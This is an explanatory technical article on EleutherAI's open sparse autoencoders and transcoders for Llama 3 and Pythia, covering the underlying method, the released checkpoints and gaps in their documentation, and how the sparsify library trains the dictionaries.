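# EleutherAI's open sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Llama 3 and Pythia

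## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the EleutherAI project

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity readable. A language model stores the information it computes about a text in long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything by itself. These networks re-express each list as a few dozen active units out of tens of thousands, and people can often tell what one of those units responds to. Researchers call a trained network of either kind a dictionary.

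In mid-2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, began releasing dictionaries for its own Pythia family of language models and Meta's Llama 3 family. It also publishes sparsify, the library that trains the dictionaries, and Delphi, a pipeline in which other language models write and test an explanation of each unit.

### Inside a transformer

Pythia and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feedforward network that processes each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer $l$ as follows, here without the notation for earlier tokens:

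$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}})$$

Both steps add to the vector, which is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Pythia's only departure from the equations is that its attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP reads $x_l$ instead of $x_l^{\text{mid}}$.

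Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the vector to a wider set of units, a simple nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original width. The units in the middle are neurons, and early interpretability research tried to understand models by studying them one at a time. This worked poorly because most neurons turned out to be "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron activates in largely unrelated contexts (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

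The usual explanation is superposition. A model learns more facts and concepts than it has neurons, and most of them come up rarely. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a particular celebrity's birthplace, which may occur less than once in a billion training tokens. If the model represents each concept as a combination of neurons (a direction in the space of activations), it can fit in more concepts than neurons. The directions overlap somewhat, but this causes little interference because two rare concepts seldom occur together. A neuron that takes part in many such combinations will look incoherent when studied alone.

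### Sparse autoencoders and the TopK rule

If concepts are directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn those directions from raw activations without labels. It has one hidden layer. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much wider vector in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder has a direction for each hidden unit, scales it by the unit's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until the sum is close to the original vector.

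The hidden units are called latents. The word "feature" is best kept for the concept a latent may represent, since training doesn't guarantee that every latent represents a concept. The expansion factor is the width of the hidden layer divided by the width of the input, so a 32x SAE has 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries.

Without some limit on the number of active latents, so wide a network could copy its input and teach nobody anything. Earlier SAEs imposed the limit through a penalty, adding the term $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ (the sum of the latent values times a constant) to the reconstruction loss. The penalty has two drawbacks. It pushes all positive latent values toward zero, including the ones that should be large, and it sets the number of active latents only indirectly, so researchers have to tune $\lambda$ by trial. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues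 (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013: keep the $k$ largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. The OpenAI team first circulated this recipe in 2024, and EleutherAI's library roughly follows it. The TopK SAE is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

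and the training loss is simply the squared reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three entries, let there be four latents, and let $k = 2$. The offset is $(1, 1, 0)$, and for simplicity each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. The activation $x = (4, 1.5, 2)$ arrives. Subtracting the offset leaves $(3, 0.5, 2)$, and the encoder takes the dot product of that vector with each row:

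| Latent | Direction | Before TopK | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.3 | 0 |

The decoder adds three times the first direction, twice the third, and the offset, which gives $\hat{x} = (4, 1, 2)$. The squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If latent 1 responds to French and latent 3 to legal writing, the SAE has represented the activation as French legal text and dropped a weak signal of whatever latent 2 detects. With $k = 3$ the reconstruction would be exact, and with $k = 1$ the squared error would rise to 4.25. Four directions cannot all be orthogonal in three dimensions, and latent 4 overlaps with latents 2 and 3, which is a small example of superposition.

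Gao and colleagues found that at 32,768 latents TopK gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the penalty method, and that the gap widened with more latents. They also worked on reducing dead latents, which permanently stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (as in the toy case) and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

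A good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are meaningful. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct activations perfectly by giving each possible one its own latent, but it would have no structure worth studying.

### Two measures of fit

The raw squared error depends on how large a model's activations happen to be, so researchers compare it with a baseline: the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$. Summed over many tokens $t$, the ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and variance explained is the remainder:

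$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

If the offset in the toy case is also the average, the baseline error for that token is $9 + 0.25 + 4 = 13.25$. The SAE explains $1 - 0.25/13.25$, or about 98%, of the variation. With $k = 1$, it would explain about 68%.

This measure treats errors in every direction alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large error in a direction they ignore. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, an early post on the method, therefore translated reconstruction loss into a change in how well the model predicts text. Cross-entropy increase is based on the same idea. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The test runs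 the model once as it is and once with the dictionary's output in place of the real activations, and subtracts the first loss from the second. If the substitution lowers the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises from 0.693 to 0.916, an increase of 0.223.

Some researchers judge an increase in loss by reporting the share of loss "recovered" relative to deleting the activations altogether. Almost any dictionary looks good on this measure, because deleting the residual stream wrecks the model. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet when its output was substituted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

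### From rebuilding an activation to imitating an MLP

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model got from one point to the next. Suppose one SAE is applied to the vector going into an MLP and another to the vector coming out. To learn how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second, a researcher has to trace the influence through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The standard methods give an answer for only one input at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that affects a later latent on a particular sentence. This does not show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish latent can be active on other sentences without any effect.

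Their remedy is the transcoder. It has the same shape as an SAE but a different target: it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. In their version,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$. In terms of the toy case, latent 1 might still detect French in the incoming vector, but its decoder direction would now hold whatever the MLP adds to the residual stream on finding French. Both measures of fit carry over. Variance explained now refers to the MLP's output, and the cross-entropy test replaces the whole MLP with the transcoder.

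The gain is that connections between latents become simple. When latent $i$ in one layer's transcoder acts directly on latent $j$ in a later layer's transcoder, at the same token, its contribution is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

The first factor is how active latent $i$ is on this input. The second is the dot product of the decoder direction of $i$ and the encoder row of $j$, both of which are learned, so it is the same for every input. A similar product with the model's token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a latent, without running any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. Influence that travels through attention heads needs an extra term that depends on the input. The analysis describes the transcoder,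 so it holds for the original MLP only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it accurately.

Two other groups had proposed transcoders earlier, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to test them thoroughly. In one blind comparison, they judged 50 random latents from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. This suggests that transcoders are about as interpretable as SAEs, but a difference of three latents in one layer of one model is too small to rank them.

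EleutherAI took up the idea in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), which replaces the penalty with TopK and adds a direct linear path from input to output (a skip transcoder). SAEs keep one practical advantage, because they can work at any hookpoint, meaning any named place in the model that produces activations, while a transcoder needs a component to imitate, usually an MLP. For example, EleutherAI trained its SAEs for Llama 3 8B on the residual stream, while those in its *sae-pythia-160m-32k* reconstruct MLP outputs.

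### The models, the people and the money

EleutherAI built Pythia for research of this kind. According to the model card for *Pythia-70M*, the suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers and vectors of 512 entries, and the largest has 36 layers and vectors of 5,120. EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and published 154 checkpoints per model. The training text is also public. It is the Pile, an 825 GiB English collection that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and code. EleutherAI also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. The models are small and only continue text, and EleutherAI warns in the card against deploying them as products.

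Llama 3 is closer than Pythia to the models people use. EleutherAI has worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Meta publishes the weights of these models but not their training text, so EleutherAI can't train a dictionary on the same text the model learned from, as it can with Pythia. It has to use a substitute, mostly RedPajama v2, an open web corpus.

How many of an SAE's latents activate depends on the text it is run on. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2 through a large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of its latents never activated. On text from the Pile, which they considered closer to that SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

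Nora Belrose led the work, trained the Llama 3 8B SAEs, supervised the explanation pipeline and came up with the skip transcoder. Caden Juang, of Northeastern University, wrote most of the pipeline's first code, and Gonçalo Paulo ran most of its experiments. Alex Mallen was their co-author on the October 2024 paper about the pipeline. For the transcoder study, Paulo trained most of the dictionaries and wrote the first draft with Stepan Shabalin. Lucia Quirke reviewed the pipeline paper and uploaded later releases, including *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*.

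Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on risks from advanced AI, funded the project. It recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose's interpretability research and for hiring other researchers to help. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied computing power for the pipeline paper and the transcoder study.

The code repository, EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024), dates from May 24, 2024. The first Llama dictionaries, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024), were online by July 9 and Pythia SAEs by August, according to the listing in EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders*. EleutherAI released the explanation pipeline on July 30, 2024, and the paper on it came out in October. Skip transcoders came out in January 2025 and the circuit-tracing work in mid-2025. The sparsify package reached version 1.3.0 on November 17, 2025, according to the release list in piwheels' *eai-sparsify*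 (2025), and that was still the current version in 2026. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, still hosted the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that year, as its page *29-eleuther_gp-res-262k* shows.

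## What EleutherAI released for Llama and Pythia

EleutherAI publishes its dictionaries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Each release is a repository with one folder per hookpoint. Each folder contains the weights and a settings file, cfg.json. Most repositories also have a model card describing the training, and the site keeps a dated log of changes, or commits.

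The hookpoint names come from the code of the model under study. `layers.24` means the output of the entire layer 24, which is the residual stream at that depth. `layers.23.mlp` means the MLP inside layer 23, and `embed_tokens` means the token vectors before any layer has added to them. Layer numbers start at zero, so EleutherAI's commit message for `layers.24` refers to the 25th layer.

The table lists the releases for the two families. It also includes a pair that EleutherAI published for a small DeepSeek model at the same time as its Llama 3.2 dictionaries. "B" stands for billion. The exact dates for the Pythia and January 2025 entries are when they were last updated.

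| Release | Hookpoints and layers | Latents | k | Training text | Date | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32x, first version | Residual stream: embeddings and all 32 layers | 131,072 | In cfg.json | RedPajama 1T sample | By 9 July 2024 | Full set of layers |
| Llama 3 8B, 32x, v2 | Residual stream: embeddings, odd layers 1–29, layer 24 | 131,072 | In cfg.json | RedPajama v2, 8.5B tokens planned | 12–16 July 2024 | Only layer 24 finished |
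| Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | MLP output: layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | 128 (layer 29) | RedPajama v2, 8.5B tokens | Summer 2024 | Two layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | Residual stream and MLP output: layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | Adjustable | RedPajama v2, 8.5B tokens | Second half of 2024 | Two layers |
| Pythia 70M | MLP output: all 6 layers | 32,768 | In cfg.json | The Pile, 8.2B tokens | 5 August 2024 | Full set of MLPs |
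| Pythia 160M | MLP output: all 12 layers | 32,768 | In cfg.json | The Pile, 8.2B tokens | 5 August 2024 | Full set of MLPs |
| Pythia 410M | MLP output, including layer 14 | 65,536 | In cfg.json | No dataset tag | 5 August 2024 | Not stated |
| Pythia 70M and 160M, deduplicated | Residual stream, including layer 2 (70M) | 32,768 | In cfg.json | No dataset tag (70M) | 15 August 2024 | Not stated |
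| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE and skip transcoder | No card | 131,072 | No card | No card | 26 January 2025 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SAE | MLP output, including layer 10 | 65,536 | 32 | FineWeb-Edu, 10B tokens | 26 January 2025 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, skip transcoder | MLPs of layers 0–15 | 65,536 | In cfg.json | FineWeb-Edu, 10B tokens | 26 January 2025 | 16 of 28 layers |
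| Llama 3.2 1B, "mntss" skip transcoder | MLPs of all 16 layers | No card | No card | No card | About June 2025 | Full set of MLPs |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "mntss" transcoder without skip | No card | No card | No card | No card | Mid-2025 | Not stated |

### Which releases cover every layer

People sometimes call these dictionaries "all-layer", which is accurate for the first Llama 3 8B release. That set has 33 SAEs, one for the embeddings and one for each of the model's 32 layers, starting at `layers.0`. EleutherAI's library instructions show how to load them all at once.

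EleutherAI renamed the folders three times on 9 July 2024, and one of the commit messages is "Fix off by one error in naming". Anyone with an older copy may need to check which layer each folder belongs to. The mistake would be easy to miss because neighbouring points on the residual stream have similar activations, so an SAE applied one layer too early could still give plausible results.

EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) covers fewer layers than the version it appears to replace. It has SAEs for the embeddings and 16 of the 32 layers (the odd-numbered ones from 1 to 29, plus layer 24). The sample code in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library's package page, pairs a set of SAEs with a list of the model's hidden states in order. This works with the first version because both lists begin with the embeddings and neither skips a layer. With v2,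 the SAE for layer 1 would get the output of layer 0, the SAE for layer 3 would get the output of layer 1, and the gap would keep growing. The program would still run without an error message because every vector has 4,096 entries.

EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B cover only layers 23 and 29. In September 2024, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* contained only SAEs for the MLPs of those layers. The wider set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, has one SAE for the residual stream and one for the MLP at each of the two layers. These SAEs are enough to study what the model represents late in its computation, but they can't show how earlier layers build those representations, because layers 0 to 22 have no SAEs.

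The Pythia releases cover every layer, but only the MLP outputs. *sae-pythia-70m-32k* has an SAE for the output of each of the model's six MLPs, and EleutherAI also released one for each of the twelve MLPs in Pythia 160M. A concept that an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream may not appear in a later MLP's output, even if the model still uses it.

The SAEs for the deduplicated Pythia models use different hookpoints from those for the ordinary models, although the repository names differ only by the word "deduped". The folder in EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k* is `layers.2`, a point on the residual stream, while the ordinary 70M set uses MLP outputs. If a researcher compared the two and found different latents, the cause could be the training data or the hookpoint.

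The largest Pythia model with SAEs from EleutherAI appears to be Pythia 410M, covered by *sae-pythia-410m-65k*. As of December 2025, EleutherAI's collection of sparse autoencoders had none for a larger Pythia model. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because the collection also omits every SAE for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

EleutherAI's 2025 releases include skip transcoders for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its larger R1 model. EleutherAI describes the transcoders on their card as covering the first 15 MLPs, but the file list has 16 folders, numbered 0 to 15. The card's author may have mistaken the last layer's number for the count. The set leaves out the last 12 of the model's 28 layers.

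EleutherAI's *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder* covers all 16 MLPs of Llama 3.2 1B. Full coverage matters for circuit tracing, where researchers try to follow influence through the whole model. EleutherAI doesn't explain the label "mntss". It probably refers to a separate Hugging Face account of that name, which has its own transcoder for the same model (mntss, in *transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B*). EleutherAI also used the label for a GPT-2 release, *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*, so it isn't specific to Llama.

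### Unfinished checkpoints

EleutherAI planned to train all 17 SAEs in v2 on a sample of RedPajama v2, about 8.5 billion tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer. According to the EleutherAI card, only the layer 24 SAE was trained on the whole sample. The other 16 are early checkpoints that EleutherAI uploaded at 7,000 steps and meant to update as training went on.

EleutherAI doesn't seem to have released the updates. The repository's log shows six commits, all made between 12 and 16 July 2024, and no more had been added by May 2025. In September 2025, fourteen months after the upload, the model card still described the SAEs as early checkpoints.

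It's hard to tell how far from finished they are. The card doesn't give the number of tokens per step, so 7,000 steps can't be converted into a share of the 8.5 billion tokens. An early checkpoint may still be good enough for some purposes, but not for comparing depths. If layer 24 in v2 had cleaner latents than layer 23, the obvious explanation would be its longer training.

An outsider also can't resume the training exactly where EleutherAI stopped. According to EleutherAI's listing, the folder for layer 3 has only the weights and the settings file. It lacks the optimizer state, which holds the running averages that guide each update. EleutherAI did include the optimizer state with the later DeepSeek transcoders, as an 828 MB file next to the learning-rate schedule and the training state.

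For most work on Llama 3 8B, the first version is the safer starting point, although its documentation also has gaps. EleutherAI tags it with RedPajama-Data-1T-Sample as the training text. The "1T" is the size of the full corpus in tokens, not the number of tokens used to train the SAEs.

### What the file sizes confirm

File sizes offer a quick check on some of these numbers. An SAE consists almost entirely of two matrices, the encoder and the decoder, and each has one entry for every pair of an activation entry and a latent. Llama 3 8B has activation vectors of 4,096 entries, and a 32x expansion gives 131,072 latents. The number of weights is therefore

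$$4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \times 2 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

or about 1.07 billion. The offsets add only 135,168 more. At two bytes per weight the file should take up 2.15 GB, which is the size of the layer 28 file in the first version. At four bytes it should take up 4.3 GB, the size of the layer 3 file in v2. The two versions thus have the same shape, and EleutherAI stored the second at twice the numerical precision.

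The same calculation works for Pythia:

| Dictionary | Width × latents × 2 | Size at four bytes | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, layer 14 MLP | 1,024 × 65,536 × 2 | 537 MB | 537 MB |
| Pythia 70M deduplicated, layer 2 | 512 × 32,768 × 2 | 134 MB | 134 MB |

The SAEs for Pythia 70M have 32,768 latents, an expansion factor of 64. Those for Pythia 160M have the same number of latents but a wider input of 768 entries, so their expansion factor is only about 43. Comparisons between the two models' SAEs therefore also involve a difference in expansion factor.

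A 64x SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.15 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it would be exactly the same size as a 32x SAE at four bytes per weight, so the check can't distinguish them. It also can't distinguish an unfinished checkpoint from a finished one, because they are the same size too.

A user has to open cfg.json to find the remaining settings. The file for layer 29 in the EleutherAI 32x release for Llama 3.1 8B lists an input width of 4,096, an expansion factor of 32 and $k = 128$, so about one latent in a thousand is active on each token. Its field for the number of latents is set to 0, which evidently makes the library calculate the number from the expansion factor, but a script that read the field directly would get the wrong number.

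Whether published results apply to these files depends partly on $k$. Paulo and colleagues explained latents from Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that they had trained on RedPajama v2, and they reported fewer than 60 active latents per token in all the SAEs they studied. The 32x SAEs have a $k$ of 128, so the paper's scores don't automatically apply to them. EleutherAI trained the 64x SAEs with MultiTopK, a loss that lets users change $k$ afterwards, so the scores apply to those SAEs only at a similar $k$.

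### Quality figures, licences and missing cards

EleutherAI gives very little information about quality. The card for the DeepSeek skip transcoders gives one measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.37. The best transcoder therefore reproduces 99% of the variation in its MLP's output, and the worst reproduces 63%. The card doesn't list the figure for each layer, so a user who loads layer 10 can't tell where in that range its transcoder falls.

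Even the 99% could be misleading. If one entry of the MLP's output varied so much that it accounted for 99% of the total variance, a dictionary could get the unexplained fraction down to 0.01 by reproducing that entry alone and getting everything else wrong. This may not have happened here, but we can't rule it out from a single number.

The other cards are less detailed. Those for Llama 3 8B v2, both Llama 3.1 8B sets, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M name the training text and the number of tokens but have no measure of fit. The EleutherAI card for the 64x set still had none in April 2026. Neuronpedia, which hosts one of these SAEs, doesn't provide one either, and it shows "No Configuration Found" where the settings for layer 29 should be.

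In March 2026, the model card for EleutherAI's *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* had only a few lines of loading code, so the $k$ of 32 in the table comes from an outside user's post, *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*. The loading code is out of date because it imports `sae`, the library's name before EleutherAI renamed it sparsify.

Several of EleutherAI's repositories have no model card, including both January 2025 releases for Llama 3.2 1B, *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* and *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*. Users can learn only the kind of dictionary, the model and a rounded number of latents, all from the repository name. The mid-2025 transcoders are even harder to identify. For example, the page for *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20* doesn't explain "sp20", which may be a sparsity setting.

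EleutherAI released both Llama 3 8B sets, both Llama 3.1 8B sets and the DeepSeek pair under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence covers only the dictionaries, so users still need to follow Meta's terms for the Llama models. The pages for Pythia 410M and the deduplicated Pythia 70M have no licence tag, and the "mntss" skip transcoder has no licence file. Anyone who wants to redistribute those weights should ask EleutherAI first.

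EleutherAI's account also holds working files from research, which helps explain some of the gaps. For instance, *sae_overlap* contains an SAE for a single MLP, with 131,000 latents and a $k$ of 32, and the folder name doesn't identify the model. The *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x* repository covers only some MLPs of a small model from Hugging Face. A repository's presence in the account doesn't indicate that anyone has tested it.

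### What a user has to measure

The model cards omit nearly all quality figures, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular layer has to measure them. The first step is to make sure the activations match the dictionary, by using the base model and the exact hookpoint in the folder name. Neuronpedia lists the 64x SAEs under the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and EleutherAI gives no evidence on how well they work on Meta's chat-tuned version.

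The next checks are the two measures of fit. Measuring variance explained takes a few thousand passages and one pass through the model, and it should quickly reveal a mismatched layer or a badly undertrained checkpoint. Measuring the cross-entropy increase takes a second pass and shows whether the part missing from the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Both are best measured on the kind of text the user plans to study, because an SAE that fits web pages well may do worse on code or chat transcripts.

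The first version has an SAE of the same size for every layer that is unfinished in v2, so it is a natural comparison for those layers. The comparison is fair only if both SAEs use the same $k$, because almost any SAE reconstructs more with a larger $k$. Users choose $k$ for the 64x SAEs and should report their choice with any result.

Counting the latents that never activate is also useful, but the count depends heavily on passage length. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in the Gemma 2 9B SAE were inactive on passages of 256 tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the figure was 5%. For Pythia 70M and 160M, a user can match the training length, which EleutherAI gives as 2,049 tokens. EleutherAI doesn't give a training length on the cards for Llama 3 8B v2 and Llama 3.1 8B, so it makes sense to try several lengths before deciding that a latent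 is dead.

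## How the sparsify library trains a dictionary

EleutherAI trains its dictionaries with sparsify, a small library originally called sae. The library works with Hugging Face language models, and users can start a run with a single command that names the model. By default, it trains SAEs on the residual stream. EleutherAI says the method roughly follows the recipe of Gao and colleagues, so their paper explains most of the choices.

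### One training step

Before training starts, the library splits the text into tokens and cuts them into passages of equal length, usually about 2,048 tokens. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The language model processes a few passages. Its own weights stay fixed throughout training.
2. At each hookpoint, a hook (a function that runs whenever that part of the model produces output) copies the activations, one vector per token.
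3. The dictionary encodes each vector, applies the TopK rule and decodes the result.
4. The library compares the output with the target and computes the loss.
5. The optimizer changes the encoder, decoder and offsets slightly to lower the loss, and the library discards the activations.

The main loss is the squared error $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$, averaged over tokens, where the target $y$ is the activation vector for an SAE and the MLP's output for a transcoder.

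According to its settings file, a small SAE for Pythia 160M was trained on batches of 8 passages of 2,049 tokens each. Each batch gave 16,392 vectors, and the SAE kept 32 of its 4,084 latents for each vector. The run had a limit of 4 million passages, or about 8.2 billion tokens, the same amount of text that EleutherAI used for its released Pythia SAEs. Reaching that limit on one GPU would take 500,000 steps.

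### Starting values, dead latents and the learning rate

In Gao and colleagues' recipe, the offset starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. The decoder directions start as random vectors of length one, and the encoder rows start out matching them. After every step, the training code rescales the decoder directions to length one. An SAE with an L1 penalty needs this rescaling because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions. A TopK SAE doesn't need it, but Gao and colleagues found it still improved reconstruction slightly.

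EleutherAI initializes its transcoders differently because there is no reason for a transcoder's encoder and decoder directions to match. It sets the decoder and the skip path to zero and the output offset to the average MLP output. The transcoder therefore begins by predicting that average for every token and explains none of the variance. The first training step can't change the encoder, because the error signal reaches the encoder through the decoder, which is still zero.

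Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for about 10 million tokens. They add their auxiliary loss for dead latents, AuxK, to the main one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the remaining error, and $\hat{e}$ is the decoder's output from the dead latents with the largest values (typically 512). The coefficient $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. The extra term increases computation by about 10%.

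EleutherAI's library includes this auxiliary loss (AuxK), but EleutherAI often turns it off. FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, keeps an early copy of the library in AlignmentResearch's *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*. The task list there marks AuxK as done, but the sample command for Llama 3 8B sets $\alpha$ to zero. The Pythia 160M run above also used $\alpha = 0$, and EleutherAI used no auxiliary loss in its transcoder study. For SAEs, the matched starting directions may be enough to keep most latents alive. Transcoders don't get that benefit because their decoders start at zero, so their dead latents are worth counting before use.

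The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. By default, sparsify makes it proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 131,072 latents gets half the rate of one with 32,768. The rule comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that the highest rate at which training converged was also proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The library sets the learning rate and the number of latents from the width of each hookpoint's output, and users can't set either separately for each hookpoint. In GPT-2 small, for example, the attention output has 768 entries and the MLP has 3,072 neurons. With an expansion factor of 32, the attention SAE would have 24,576 latents and the MLP SAE would have 98,304, and the MLP SAE would train at half the attention SAE's learning rate. This is probably good enough for most work, since Gao and colleagues found that the best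 learning rate in GPT-2 small varied by less than a factor of two across layers and kinds of activation.

### Computing activations on the fly

The main design choice in sparsify is that it never stores activations on disk. It computes them when it needs them and then throws them away. Storing them would take a great deal of space. For the 8.5 billion tokens behind EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 SAEs, with 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, one layer comes to

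$$8.5 \times 10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 70 \text{ TB}$$

The 17 SAEs that EleutherAI planned for the second Llama 3 8B release would have needed about 1.2 petabytes.

Earlier projects could save activations because they used far fewer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes saving 5 to 50 million vectors and passing over them one to three times. Even at the width of Llama 3 8B, 50 million vectors would take up only about 0.4 TB.

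The drawback, which EleutherAI acknowledges in the library's documentation, is that every new trial has to run the language model again. Comparing five values of $k$ on the same layer, for example, takes five full passes through the text.

The share of computation spent running the model depends on how many dictionaries train on each pass. For Llama 3 8B, running the model takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and training one 32x SAE without any shortcuts takes 6.4 billion. Running the model is therefore about 70% of the work with one SAE, and about 13% with SAEs at 16 layers. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips calculations with zeros and can reduce the computation for SAE training by up to a factor of six. The full reduction would raise those shares to about 94% and 48%. With or without it, the design is better suited to training many layers once than to tuning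 one layer repeatedly.

As a middle course, a library can compute activations during training but hold many in memory and shuffle them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a run with 32 batches in such a buffer, where shuffling made the training signal less noisy. Tokens from the same passage tend to resemble each other, and the 16,392 vectors in each batch of the Pythia run came from only eight passages. Larger batches reduce this problem.

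### MultiTopK

A dictionary trained with one value of $k$ doesn't necessarily work at another. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and then changed $k$. Reconstruction worsened gradually at lower values. At higher values, it kept improving until $k$ was slightly above the training value, then became much worse.

The likely reason is that training ignores every latent below the cutoff. If $k$ is 128, the latent that ranks 129th on a token has no effect on the loss for that token, so nothing corrects its value. When a user later raises $k$ to 512, the decoder adds hundreds of these uncorrected values.

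MultiTopK trains with two cutoffs at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

Each term is the squared error with that many latents active. With $k = 128$, the second term also trains the latents ranked 129th to 512th, though with less weight. Gao and colleagues found that this was enough for reconstruction to keep improving at every higher $k$ they tried, but it made reconstruction slightly worse at the original $k$.

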